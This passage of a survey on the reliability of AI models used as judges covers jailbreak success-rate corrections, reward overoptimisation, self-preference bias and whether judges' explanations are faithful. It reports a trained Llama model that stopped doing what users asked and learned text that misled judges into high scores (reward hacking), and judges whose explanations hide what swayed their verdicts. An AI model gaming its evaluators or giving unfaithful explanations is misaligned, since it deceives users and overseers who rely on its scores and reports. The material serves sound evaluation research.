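Writing a precise definition of harm into the prompt may not settle such cases. Alloula and colleagues tried this with judges including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and found that the judges mostly applied their default standard of what is unsafe when the stated policy differed from it. A judge with a high kappa on one company's policy may therefore have a default standard that is already close to that policy, in which case it would do worse for a company that allows more or less.

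### Correcting the success rate

Schwinn and colleagues recommend multiplying an attack's reported success rate by the judge's precision, the share of flagged successes that are real. An attack with a reported rate of 90% and a precision of 20% would have a corrected rate of 18%, while one with a reported rate of 50% and a precision of 60% would have a corrected rate of 30%. In the paper's main example, the attack with the highest reported rate had the lowest corrected rate.

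This adjustment removes false alarms but doesn't correct for harmful outputs the judge missed. The error-rate formula used for win rates corrects for both, provided someone has measured the judge's error rates on the right material. Those rates can differ between models, as Fiedler found, even when the judge's accuracy doesn't. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two models each give harmful answers half the time, and the judge is 80% accurate on both. On the first model, it catches 90% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 30% of harmless ones, which gives a measured harm rate of 60%. On the second, it catches 76% and wrongly flags 16%, which gives 46%, so the first model looks 14 points worse even though the two are equally safe. Comparisons between attacks can mislead in the same way, so Chouldechova and colleagues want a judge's errors reported for each attack as well as each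 model.

Few benchmarks publish even one pair of error rates for their judge. MLCommons, an industry consortium, does so for version 0.5 of its benchmark of adversarial prompts, reporting a false-safe rate of 17.1% and a false-unsafe rate of 29.7%. If these are shares of the truly unsafe and truly safe answers, respectively, then before any correction a model that never broke the rules would be marked unsafe on about 30% of its answers, and one that broke them 10% of the time would be marked unsafe on 35%.

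Another remedy in the audit is to wait for several flagged outputs before counting a request as successful. With a precision of 27% and independent errors, five flags give a 79% chance that at least one is right, and ten give 96%. But if the judge misclassifies every answer to a particular request in the same way, ten flags are hardly better than one. Having a person read a few of the flagged outputs would be safer.

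Schwinn and colleagues also offer ReliableBench, a benchmark of the 41 requests on which the judges did best. Average accuracy on these is 70%, up from 57% according to the text or 53% according to a figure caption. Part of that gain is probably luck, since the researchers used the same outputs to choose the requests and to measure accuracy on them. Even at 70%, the judges are wrong on three outputs in ten. The benchmark also leaves out the requests that are hardest to judge, so a model could improve on it while remaining dangerous on the rest.

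Bin Safi suggests printing how often a judge used each label, a check that needs no human labels. A judge that labels hundreds of answers evasive and none harmful deserves a closer look. This check can catch a judge that has stopped using a label, but not one that applies it to the wrong answers.

To check whether agreement holds under an attack, people have to label outputs from that attack, including some that the judge cleared. The cleared outputs take the most labeling effort because harmful answers can be rare among them. In the example with 10,000 outputs, the judge missed 20 harmful answers among the 9,330 outputs it didn't flag, so a random sample of 400 unflagged outputs would contain, on average, fewer than one harmful answer. As with other rare faults, people would also need to read outputs that other judges had flagged.

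## Does agreement hold when models are trained or selected to please the judge?

Most of the agreement rates so far come from answers that nobody had optimised for the judge. But developers also train models to get higher scores from a judge, or have a model write several answers and keep the one the judge scores highest. Supporters of replacing human raters expect a judge that agrees with people on ordinary answers to work well for these uses too. Critics expect the agreement to break down, because training or selecting for high scores also favours answers that the judge overrates, even if they are too rare to affect its agreement rate on ordinary answers.

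### Selecting the judge's mistakes

Suppose a judge's score is an answer's true quality plus a random error, and quality and error vary equally. This judge picks the better of two random answers 75% of the time. An answer with a very high score is probably good, but it has probably also had a lucky error. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula for the expected quality of an answer with a given score. If quality and error are independent and normally distributed with a mean of zero, it is:

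expected quality = score × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error))

If quality and the judge's error have equal variance, each makes up half of a high score on average. Picking the highest-scoring of 100 answers raises the score by about 3.5 standard deviations of quality, but raises quality itself by only 1.8. The developer still gets a better answer on average, and searching through more answers never makes the expected result worse.

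The quality of the selected answer can fall if the judge also makes rare, large errors. Suppose one answer in 1,000 gets the top score because of a flaw in the judge, although its quality is two standard deviations below average. Only about 0.2% of random pairs include such an answer, so the judge's agreement rate hardly changes. But the more answers the developer searches through, the more likely it is that one of these bad answers is selected.

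| Answers to choose from | Chance that the winner exploits the flaw | Average quality if the judge had no flaw | Average quality with the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 10 | 1% | 1.09 | 1.06 |
| 100 | 10% | 1.77 | 1.41 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 2.29 | −0.42 |

Researchers call this overoptimisation: the proxy score keeps rising while the real goal stalls or falls.

Gao and colleagues measured the effect with a large reward model in place of people, because enough human votes would have cost too much. The large model labelled 100,000 comparisons, and smaller reward models learned from those labels. The researchers then used a small model's score either to pick the best of *n* answers or to train a language model. Either way, the large model's score first rose and then fell as they optimised harder. When they picked the best of *n*, the curve was close to:

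quality gain = d × (α − βd)

Here d, the square root of the KL divergence, measures how far the chosen answers have moved from the language model's usual ones, and α and β depend on the reward model. The gain peaks at d = α/2β and falls to zero at twice that distance. The researchers chose this formula from results with up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted results with up to 60,000.

More labels raise the peak only slowly. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) derive that the largest gain M comparisons can support grows roughly with √log M, so going from 10,000 to 100,000 comparisons raises the ceiling by only about 12%. This rule closely fitted their experiments, which used a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of people and up to 300,000 comparisons. The result weakens one attraction of cheap AI labels, since ten times as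 many labels don't allow much more optimisation.

In both studies, the labels came from the same large model that defined quality, so they had no systematic bias. Reward models trained on human labels therefore face overoptimisation too. The two sides disagree about whether AI labels make overoptimisation start sooner or make it harder to notice.

### How people rate models trained on AI labels

The best evidence for substitution comes from people's ratings of the finished models. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic replaced human labels about harm with a model's. A model first criticised and rewrote its own harmful answers, and the researchers trained it on the rewrites. It then wrote pairs of answers to provocative prompts, and a language model chose the less harmful answer in each pair, using a principle picked at random from a list of 16. The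 researchers trained a reward model on the resulting 182,831 AI labels about harm and 135,296 human labels about helpfulness. Crowdworkers found the final assistant less harmful, at a given level of helpfulness, than assistants trained entirely on human labels.

The test somewhat favoured the assistant trained on AI labels. The people who labelled harm for the human-trained assistant chose the less harmful answer, which probably rewarded evasive replies. But the crowdworkers who rated the finished assistants were told to prefer an answer that explained its objection over an evasive one. The human-trained assistant may therefore have lost votes for evasiveness it had learned from its training labels.

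Bai and colleagues also saw overoptimisation. With too much training, the assistant became overly harsh, or added stock phrases such as "valid, valued, and cared for" to its replies to harmful prompts. Rewriting the principles to discourage overreaction seemed to help.

*RLAIF vs. RLHF*, from Google, more directly compares training on human labels with training on AI labels. People rated the outputs of otherwise similar models trained each way.

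| Human ratings | Trained on AI labels | Trained on human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries: preferred to the starting model's | 71% | 73% |
| Helpful dialogue: preferred to the starting model's | 63% | 64% |
| Harmless dialogue: answers rated harmless | 88% | 76% |

When people compared the two trained models directly, they preferred the one trained on AI labels 50% of the time on summaries and 52% on helpful dialogue. Both wrote longer answers than the starting model, but still beat it after the researchers adjusted for length.

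With the best prompts, the AI labels matched human judgments on 78% of summary comparisons and 69% of helpfulness comparisons, though the summary figure covers only pairs where the human rater was confident. Labels from a much smaller labeller matched human judgments on only 63% of summary comparisons, yet the model trained on them still beat the starting model in 68% of comparisons. Training seems to work despite many wrong labels, presumably because some of the errors cancel out.

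These ratings are of finished models, so they don't show how much further training either kind of label would have supported. The researchers warn that a reward model goes "stale" because it learned from the starting model's answers, and the model's answers gradually change during training. When they replaced the reward model with the small labeller, which scored each new answer directly, people preferred the result 60% of the time.

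AI feedback now has a wider role than it did in these experiments. Lambert describes how developers went from using it in place of human preference labels to having models score answers against written criteria, in order to train on tasks without checkable answers. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) from Meta and Yale write in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* that human or AI feedback is still the main way to train models on such tasks.

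### How a consistent judge can hide the problem

Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) built *AlpacaFarm* to simulate human raters so that researchers could test training methods cheaply. They first tried GPT-4 with a single prompt. It agreed with people about as often as another person did, roughly two-thirds of the time, but its verdicts varied much less than people's. To add variation, they created a pool of 13 simulated raters from three models and a range of prompts, and flipped a quarter of the labels at random.

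The noise affected the result. When people supplied both the training labels and the final votes, the trained models' win rate rose and then fell as the reward model's score climbed. The noisy pool reproduced this pattern, but when GPT-4 supplied both the labels and the votes, the win rate did not fall. A researcher relying on GPT-4 would have concluded that training could safely continue for much longer.

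Dubois and colleagues suggest that inconsistent human labels produce a less accurate reward model, which leaves more errors to exploit. If so, consistency is an advantage of model judges. But GPT-4 was also grading models trained to produce answers it preferred, so its votes couldn't show whether those preferences were flawed. To find out how good the models were, the researchers had people compare the models' answers with those of Davinci003, an older OpenAI model.

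| Training | Wins against Davinci003, by human vote |
|---|---|
| Human labels | 55% |
| GPT-4 labels | 50% |
| None beyond the starting model | 44% |
| Labels from the noisy pool | 43% |

GPT-4's labels improved the model, but by about half as much as human labels did. The five-point gap is only about twice its standard error, so the true gap could be smaller. The same small group of crowdworkers supplied the human training labels and the final votes, so the model trained on their labels may have learned their particular tastes. The crowdworkers liked long answers, and the best training method more than doubled answer length. Their votes put a 7-billion-parameter model slightly ahead of ChatGPT, which had instructions to keep its answers short.

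The 43% for the noisy pool isn't evidence against AI labels in general, because the researchers deliberately corrupted a quarter of that pool's labels. They recommend the noisy pool for comparing training methods and a single consistent judge for training a model that people will use.

### Judges that reason before they score

Liu and colleagues tested whether judges that reason at length before scoring are harder to exploit. A strong open model, gpt-oss-120b, stood in for human raters and scored answers from 0 to 9. They trained smaller Qwen3 models to imitate its scores, some with a reasoning step and some without. They then trained three other language models to get high scores from these small judges and had gpt-oss-120b grade the results.

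Nearly all the trained models eventually got close to the top score from the judge used to train them. Their grades from gpt-oss-120b varied much more, and the small judges' agreement with gpt-oss-120b before training poorly predicted those grades.

| Small judge | Agreement with gpt-oss-120b (alpha) | Grades from gpt-oss-120b by the end of training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B, no reasoning | 0.88 | Fell |
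| Qwen3 14B, no reasoning, with written criteria | 0.90 | Fell |
| Qwen3 8B, reasoning, trained only on scores | 0.86 | Fell |
| Qwen3 8B, reasoning, also trained on gpt-oss-120b's reasoning | 0.89 | Rose |
| Qwen3 4B, reasoning, also trained on gpt-oss-120b's reasoning | 0.86 | Rose |

The judge with the highest agreement still led to overoptimisation, and two judges with an agreement of 0.86 had opposite results. This is direct evidence that agreement on ordinary answers doesn't show how reliable a judge will be when models are trained or selected to please it.

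The rising grades came from deception, so they aren't evidence in favor of reasoning judges. When the researchers read the answers of a Llama 3.1 8B model that had done especially well, they found that it no longer did what users asked. It had learned to write text that misled judges into giving high scores, and it used the same strategy in over 100 answers they checked. The strategy still misled gpt-oss-120b after the researchers changed the judge's instructions to warn against it.

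The strategy also worked on a different judge, GPT-4.1, which compared the answers in the creative writing part of Arena-Hard. The model scored 89.6% there, between Gemini 2.5 (85.2%) and OpenAI's o3 (92.4%). A second Llama model, trained against a judge that compared pairs of answers, scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on hard prompts, even with the benchmark's adjustment for style.

Checking a small judge with a stronger one can therefore catch some overoptimisation, as it did with the non-reasoning judges, but it can also miss a complete failure. One likely reason is that the small judges had learned from gpt-oss-120b's reasoning and shared its weaknesses, though that doesn't explain why the strategy also worked on GPT-4.1. The other two language models did much less well on Arena-Hard, and the best current judges may recognise this strategy. A person reading a handful of the answers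 would have noticed that they didn't do what users had asked.

### Correcting a leaderboard for length

Developers can exploit a judge without training against it. The AlpacaEval leaderboard has GPT-4 Turbo compare each model's answers to 805 prompts with a fixed set of answers by GPT-4 Turbo. Its designers didn't correct for length at first, because people had shown a similar preference for long answers. This mattered once the leaderboard became a target. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-4 Turbo won only 22.9% of comparisons with its own normal answers when told to be concise, but 64.3% when told to give as much detail as possible.

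Their correction estimates what the win rate would be if both answers were the same length. They fit a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts, with three terms:

log-odds of a win = model + φ × tanh(length difference / its standard deviation) + prompt difficulty

The model term measures the model's quality relative to GPT-4 Turbo, and the difficulty term accounts for prompts on which GPT-4 Turbo is unusually strong or weak. The coefficient φ measures how much the model gains from longer answers. The tanh function levels off, so a huge difference in length counts for little more than a large one. The adjusted win rate is the average of the fitted regression's predictions over all the prompts, with the length term set to zero.

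Suppose a model is exactly as good as GPT-4 Turbo, φ is 1, and its answers are one standard deviation longer. The length term is tanh(1), or 0.76, which gives a raw win rate of 68%. Without the length term, the log-odds are zero and the win rate is 50%.

With the correction, GPT-4 Turbo's win rate against its own normal answers ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6%. An older version of GPT-4 with short answers rose 20 places on the leaderboard, while a Mistral-based model that returned the best of 16 answers fell eight. The rank correlation with Chatbot Arena rose from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models, but with so few models, the improvement could be due to chance (p = 0.07).

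A correction for length bias can also be gamed. Dubois and colleagues cut most of GPT-4's answers to a few characters and left intact only strong answers of about normal length. The regression attributed the losses to the short length, so the correction raised the win rate from 3.7% to 25.9%. Limiting φ as a safeguard reduced this to 12.2%, still more than three times the uncorrected rate. The method can also remove only the biases it includes, and judges have weaknesses other than length. For example, a fixed, uninformative response once topped leaderboards of this kind.

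### When the judge wrote one of the answers

A judge may also favour answers that resemble its own. This bias is hard to measure, because a model that picks its own answer may be choosing the better one. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to separate bias from correct judgement by comparing answers of equal quality. Twenty models answered 100 prompts, and GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored every answer out of 10. Two answers counted as equal if their average scores were within 0.25 points.

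Each of the 20 models then judged equal pairs in both orders. Some pairs included its own answer, while others had two answers from other models, one of which the researchers had named as the target. The measure is:

self-preference = share of pairs where it picks its own answer both times − share where it picks the target both times

The second share accounts for judges that often change their verdict when the order changes. LongCat-Flash-Chat picked its own answer in 74% of pairs and the target in 43%, a self-preference of 31 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 picked its own in 19% and the target in 42%, so it favoured other models' answers by 23 points. Of the 20 models, eight favoured their own answers, nine favoured others' and three were close to neutral.

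Yang and colleagues write that stronger models often favour their own answers more, but their results don't show a clear pattern. Thirteen of the models could reliably tell a good answer from a much worse one. Of these, six clearly favoured their own answers, four clearly favoured others' and three did neither.

The measure also doesn't fully separate self-preference from taste. A judge that always picks the longer answer and always writes the longest one would pick its own answer every time, but would pick the target only half the time, because the target is the longer of the two in half the pairs. Its self-preference would be 50 points, though it applies the same rule to every answer. Some of the pairs counted as equal may not have been, since GPT-5 and Gemini differed by 0.54 points on average when scoring the same answer. In 79.8% of deliberately difficult cases, three human experts agreed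 with the method about whether two answers were equal.

Other recent studies disagree about how common self-preference is. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), GPT-5.5 scored its own answers 0.86 points higher on average than other models' answers, while Grok 4.3 scored its own 0.67 points lower. The apparent self-preference disappeared when the researchers controlled for other differences. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that every judge ranked its own medical answers more favourably than other judges ranked them. Hiding which model wrote an answer made almost no difference.

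That last result suggests that a judge's preference for an answer mostly doesn't depend on identifying who wrote it. A model that includes a warning in its own medical advice will probably also reward one in anyone else's. The warning might be important, but only doctors' ratings could show whether it is. For a leaderboard, the source of the preference hardly matters, because a developer whose model is also the judge has an advantage either way.

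A model's advantage from judging itself can be smaller than it looks. On AlpacaEval, Mistral Large's win rate rose from 32.7% to 45.5% when the judge was changed from GPT-4 Turbo to Mistral Large. But GPT-3.5's win rate also rose, from 19.3% to 28.9%, so most of the increase came from Mistral Large scoring all the models higher. The ranking of the five models tested stayed the same.

A judge can still be biased when its own answers are left out of a comparison, because developers often train new models on text from older ones. *Preference Leakage* (2025) found that judges favour "student" models trained on data from a model related to the judge. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) lists three such relationships: the judge and the model that wrote the data are the same, one is descended from the other, or both belong to the same family. The bias was stronger for smaller students and harder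 to detect on subjective questions, which have no answer key to check against. In the medical study, judges favoured answers from other models in their family about as much as they favoured their own.

Developers can reduce self-preference by choosing a judge from a family that had no part in training the models under test, if they know what data those models were trained on. They can also have the judge compare answers separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, then take the majority verdict. In a study by Yang and colleagues, this reduced self-preference by an average of 31.5% across four models, but LongCat-Flash-Chat's fell by 70%, so the other three averaged much less.

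### Human ratings while the model trains

Human labels collected before training can't show whether a judge is safe to train against, because the trained model's answers don't exist yet. People need to compare the model's latest answers with the starting model's at regular intervals, using new prompts and without knowing which model wrote which answer. If the judge's score keeps rising while people prefer the latest answers less often, the developer should stop training or collect new labels on those answers.

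Collecting human ratings during training needn't cost much. *AlpacaFarm* paid $242 for human votes on one model's answers to 805 prompts, which gives a margin of error of about 3.5 points. Rating ten versions would cost $2,420, less than the $3,000 it paid for its human training labels. Starting early is worthwhile because its models usually peaked early in training. The versions it compared after training on simulated labels came from steps 30 and 40 of a planned 390.

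To compare human and AI labels fairly, researchers would have to train one model on each, continue past the point where quality peaks, and have people rate both models throughout. The resulting quality curves would show whether models trained on AI labels peak sooner, or lower, than those trained on human labels. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* gives only one point on each curve. *AlpacaFarm* gives the whole curve for human labels but only one human-rated point for GPT-4's labels. Raters in such a study should also check whether each answer does what the user asked, since people can favor length and polish too.

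## Do a judge's explanations show why it decided?

A model judge gives written reasons with its verdict, whereas a vote on Arena does not. Zheng and colleagues named these explanations as one of the two main benefits of model judges, along with scale. People can explain their choices too, but it costs more. *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) had annotators compare pairs of answers on five criteria and write a reason for each choice. This took about 12 minutes per pair at $25 an hour, or $5 a pair. A model judge's comparison costs about a cent, including the reasons.

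A judge's explanation might persuade a reader that the verdict is right, help the reader notice that it's wrong, or report what caused it. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it reports what caused the verdict. An explanation can be persuasive, and even accurate, without being faithful.

For example, GPT-4 reversed its verdict when the two answers about business etiquette in Japan swapped places. It first praised GPT-3.5's answer for including advice on dress and on learning Japanese phrases, which Vicuna's lacked. After the swap, it praised Vicuna's answer for including advice on titles and eye contact, which GPT-3.5's lacked. Both explanations are right about what the answers contain, but the order of the answers decided the verdict, and neither explanation mentions it.

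### Persuading the people who disagreed

When a rater's vote on MT-Bench differed from GPT-4's, Zheng and colleagues showed the rater GPT-4's judgment and asked whether it was reasonable. The rater could call it wrong, call it reasonable but keep the original vote, or call it reasonable and ask to change the vote. Raters found the judgment reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%. If both figures are shares of all the cases shown, raters called the judgment reasonable but kept their vote in 41% and called it wrong in 25%.

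Zheng and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's judgments may help people judge better. This is plausible when a judgment includes a claim the rater can check. In one case, the task was to write headlines about bio-energy that dealt carefully with its ethical dilemmas, and GPT-4's criticism of one answer was that its headlines never mentioned ethics. A rater who had overlooked this could reread the headlines and see whether the criticism was right.

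But the explanations may also have swayed the raters. They saw an argument for only one side, and the Japan example shows that GPT-4 could produce a sensible argument for either. There was no control group, so some raters might have changed their minds after a second look without any explanation. A better test would use questions with known answers and show some raters an argument for the right verdict and others an argument for the wrong one. If both arguments persuaded equally many raters, the judge's explanations would be persuading people whether or not the verdict was right.

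The 75% and 34% are therefore evidence that the explanations persuade people, but they don't show whether the explanations are faithful. They are also a reason to hide the judge's explanations from anyone labelling a human sample. GPT-4 agreed with 66% of first-turn votes when ties counted. If raters had switched to GPT-4's verdict in 34% of the remaining cases, agreement would have risen to about 78% without any improvement in the judge.

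### Finding the judge's mistakes

An explanation can expose an error if it contains steps a reader can check. For example, anyone reading GPT-4's working on the book prices could see that it had added them up wrongly.

In another case, Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 solve a problem itself before grading two answers. The problem asked how many integers satisfy |x + 5| < 10. One assistant gave the correct answer, 19. The other correctly found that the integers run from −14 to 4, but counted 20 of them. GPT-4's own solution repeated the second assistant's reasoning almost word for word, including the miscount, and GPT-4 chose that answer. When asked the question separately, it answered 19. A reader could find the error by counting the integers, but would have to compare GPT-4's solution with the second assistant's answer to see where the error came from.

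Most explanations contain no sums to check. Mikhailov and colleagues tested whether people could recognise a wrong verdict from the explanation alone. Annotators read explanations in English, Norwegian and Urdu without seeing the prompts or answers, and noted which verdict each one supported. When the judge had disagreed with the human label, the annotators recovered the judge's verdict from 87% of the explanations and the human one from only 2%. Wrong verdicts therefore usually come with explanations that support them, so checking whether an explanation contradicts its verdict won't find many errors. Readers who could see the answers might have caught more, for example by spotting a false claim about what an answer contained. The verdicts were also wrong only in the sense that they disagreed with a single annotator's label, which a second person had reviewed.

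A judge can also reach the right verdict for poor reasons. In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) split experts' written reasons for their preferences into separate points. Nineteen models each compared the same answers and listed their five main reasons, and another model matched these one-to-one with the experts' points. Even the best models matched only about 40% of the points. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini chose the experts' preferred answer about equally often, but o3-mini's match rate was almost 50% lower.

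In one comparison, a user wanted short advertisements, of at most 100 characters, for a game called Tips. The experts preferred answer B because answer A left out the product's name, went over the limit and used hashtags. They also noted that B failed to tell people to play in advance. o3-mini also preferred B, but it praised the emoji and the heading that described the ads as under 100 characters. It matched none of the experts' four points, while o3 matched three.

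A low match rate doesn't prove that a model's reasons are bad, because the experts may have missed some valid ones. Some items also have seven expert points, so a model that gives five reasons can match at most 71% of them. A high match rate doesn't prove that the explanation is faithful either, since a model could list the reasons people usually give without having used them.

### Labels that judges follow and don't mention

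To test whether an explanation is faithful, researchers can change something that shouldn't affect the verdict, then check whether the verdict changes and whether the explanation mentions it. Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025), in *The Silent Judge*, did this with 100 pairs of answers to questions from ELI5, a collection of simple explanations from Reddit. They told GPT-4o that one answer dated from 2025 and the other from 1950, then swapped these invented dates. GPT-4o chose the first answer 72% of the time when it had the newer date and 42% when it had the older one. None of its explanations mentioned the dates, citing qualities such as clarity and completeness instead.

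*The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) extended the test to six judges, six kinds of label and 100 pairs of stories from LitBench, a creative writing benchmark. The table shows the story results for three kinds of label. The shift is in percentage points towards the story labelled as newer, written by a human or by an educated author, and "mentioned" is the share of explanations that referred to the label.

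| Judge | Date: shift | Date: mentioned | Human or AI: shift | Human or AI: mentioned | Education: shift | Education: mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16 | 0% | 16 | 0% | 8 | 1.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 9 | 1% | 7 | 0% | 19 | 3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 31 | 0% | 45 | 1.5% | 35 | 6.5% |
| Qwen3 235B | 29 | 5% | 25 | 0% | 74 | 13% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 71 | 0% | 25 | 0% | 65 | 1.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 14 | 0% | 11 | 0% | 46 | 5.5% |

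Across all the labels, the average shift was about 23 points on the stories, where explanations mentioned the label 2% of the time, and 18 points on the ELI5 questions, where they mentioned it 10% of the time. With 100 pairs per test, a shift of a few points could be due to chance, but most shifts in the table are far larger.

On the ELI5 questions, two judges mentioned the dates more often, Gemma in 46% of its explanations and Qwen in 57%. The dates still shifted their verdicts by 37 and 32 points. The two judges also mentioned the authors' supposed ethnicity in 25% and 46% of explanations, yet that label had almost no overall effect on their verdicts. So a label's presence or absence in an explanation may not show whether it affected the verdict.

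A date can be relevant, since a factual answer from 1950 may well be out of date, but if a judge weighs the date for that reason, its explanation should mention it. A more serious limitation is that the judges gave their verdict before their explanation, so the explanation could only justify a choice already made. The models are also old, and current ones may mention such influences more often.

Putting the reasoning first may not solve the problem. The 2025 paper *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* gave reasoning models questions with the correct answer hidden in the prompt as a hint. As Marioriyad and colleagues summarise it, the models often followed the hint but rarely acknowledged it in their reasoning. These models were answering questions rather than judging answers, but a judge that solves the problem first does much the same task.

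Researchers can also look for causes inside the model. In *Opening LLM Judges*, Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026) altered the activations of 41 open-weight judges as they ran. Changes made about 58% of the way through a model's layers could reverse its verdict, although the verdict couldn't be read directly from the activations until about 91%. The researchers also located pathways that carry position and length bias.

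They then trained a small classifier on the activations of 50 judges comparing LLMBar's deliberately misleading pairs. The judges' own verdicts matched the human labels 46% of the time. The classifier matched them 85% of the time, or 69% after the researchers removed the influence of length and other surface features. A judge's activations can therefore contain information about which answer is better that isn't used in its verdict. The researchers didn't examine written explanations, but their methods could help test them, for instance by checking whether a judge mentions length when its length pathway determined the verdict.

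### Reasoning before the verdict

Reasoning can make a verdict more accurate whether or not it reports the verdict's true cause, because it gives the judge intermediate results to work from. Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, tested three small Qwen3 models on RewardBench with reasoning switched on and off. These are the accuracies for the largest, which has 4 billion parameters:

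| Prompt | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, no reasoning | 95.1% | 60.1% | 84.2% | 77.1% |
| With a rubric, no reasoning | 93.2% | 68.9% | 95.3% | 78.5% |
| Plain, with reasoning | 96.1% | 78.8% | 87.7% | 96.1% |

Reasoning raised average accuracy by about 10 points while using less than twice the computation. It also made the judge harder to influence. When the prompt claimed that 90% of people preferred one of the answers, the judge's consistency was 92% with reasoning and 87% without.

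The benefit is much less clear when the judge predicts people's preferences. Mikhailov and colleagues asked 12 judges for a reason before each verdict and measured agreement with people by macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores for the possible verdicts. When a judge assessed all five criteria in one call, asking for reasons raised the average by 1.4 points. But three weak judges, which often failed to return a usable verdict when they weren't asked for reasons, gained an average of 7 points each, while the other nine lost an average of about half a point.

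Reasoning may also matter less for the strongest models. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) measured how consistent judges were when they gave a verdict without first explaining it. On easy items, most became less consistent. On hard items, weaker models such as Qwen3-30B became much less consistent, while a few of the best, including DeepSeek-V3, stayed about the same or improved slightly.

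Developers can train a judge to reason better, but the usual reward doesn't encourage honest explanations. *Think-J* (2025) rewarded a judge's reasoning when it led to the correct verdict, and the resulting judge beat others fine-tuned in different ways from the same model and data. But this reward is the same for true and false reasons if the verdict is right. Wang and colleagues found that training on verdicts alone made a judge's reasons match experts' reasons less closely. Rewarding the reasons as well raised the match from 25% to 37%, and the judge scored 82% on JudgeBench, 7 points more than with verdict-only training.

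### Breaking the verdict into criteria

A rubric makes the reasons easier to check by replacing one broad verdict with a list of specific criteria. The judge answers yes or no to each, and a script adds up the points. OpenAI's HealthBench, for example, uses criteria written by physicians. The experts' four points about the advertisements would give this rubric:

| Criterion | Answer A | Answer B |
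|---|---|---|
| Names the product | No | Yes |
| Keeps every ad within 100 characters | No | Yes |
| Avoids hashtags | No | Yes |
| Tells people to play in advance | Yes | No |
| Total | 1 of 4 | 3 of 4 |

A person can check each entry against the text, and a program could count the characters without a judge. The entries explain the total, because the script calculates it only from them. It may still be unclear why the judge answered yes or no to a particular criterion, but a reader can check whether the answer was right without knowing why the judge gave it.

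Rubrics can bring judges close to human agreement, as in *One Assistant, Many Memories*. In the study by Jayarao and colleagues, a rubric helped the 1.7-billion and 4-billion-parameter judges more than reasoning did on safety questions, probably because it defined a proper refusal. The smallest judge, with 0.6 billion parameters, did worse with the safety rubric than without it. The researchers wrote a separate rubric for each part of the benchmark, so some of the gain may come from telling the judge which rules the benchmark's labels follow.

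A judge can assess every criterion on a checklist correctly and still choose the wrong answer overall. If playing in advance is the main idea of the advertising campaign, answer A might deserve to win despite failing the other three criteria. Someone has to choose the criteria and their weights, and that choice often affects which answer wins. In 10% of comparisons, Mikhailov and colleagues' annotators preferred one answer on one criterion and the other answer on another.

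Individual entries can be wrong too. Most of the judges Chen and colleagues tested missed a deleted "may", and a judge that misses this could pass an overstated claim on an accuracy criterion. Deng and colleagues replaced students' science answers with fixed phrases. Their judge rejected more than 90% of these, but it sometimes accepted the single word "solution" and justified this with a correct argument it had reconstructed from the reference answer. Anyone who compared the justification with the one-word answer would immediately notice that they didn't match.

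Broad criteria make it easier for a judge to rationalise its verdict. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) had five small models compare summaries, then padded one summary with repetition. With a plain prompt, 4% to 11% of verdicts shifted towards the padded summary. When the prompt told the judge to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency, 9% to 14% shifted. At most 2% shifted when the judge had to quote evidence for each criterion, then score the summaries using only those notes. Judges that quoted evidence also called most near-identical summaries a tie, which may account for some of their stability. The study gives no margins of error.

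Assessing each rubric criterion in a separate call can reduce a judge's agreement with people. When Mikhailov and colleagues asked the judges for reasons, separate calls lowered macro-F1 for all 12 judges, by 3 points on average, and produced explanations twice as long. Without reasons, the difference was only 0.2 points. A developer who wants reasons to audit may therefore do better to have the judge assess all the criteria in one call, with a short reason for each.

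## How much human checking is enough to trust a judge?

Developers often justify using a model judge with one figure, such as 80% agreement with people. Such a figure, including the one for MT-Bench, means little unless readers also know how often people agree with each other.

The judge's agreement with experts and the experts' agreement with each other should be measured on the same items. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), one expert labelled 320 chatbot responses and another labelled 100 of them. One label had four options for what happened to a chatbot's claim after a user disputed it. On this label, the judge's kappa with the first expert was 0.52, close to the experts' kappa of 0.54 with each other. But where both experts chose the same option, the judge matched them only 44.9% of the time. This rose to 85.2% when the only options were keeping or dropping the claim.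 The similar kappas and the low match rate may conflict partly because the two kappas were calculated on different sets of responses.

An agreement rate also needs an uncertainty range. With 100 items, a rate of 80% has a margin of error of about 8 points.

The developer then has to decide how much worse than a person the judge may be. This margin should be set before the results are in, since it is easy to find one afterwards that the judge meets. A non-inferiority test checks whether the data rule out a shortfall larger than the margin. That is stricter than finding no significant difference between the judge and people, because on a small enough sample even a poor judge won't differ significantly.

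A margin of zero is too strict for most purposes. *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026), a study of scoring students' responses, accepts a model in place of a person if agreement within the group of raters doesn't fall at all. Under that rule, a judge exactly as good as the person it replaced would fail about half the time by chance.

### Leaving out one rater at a time

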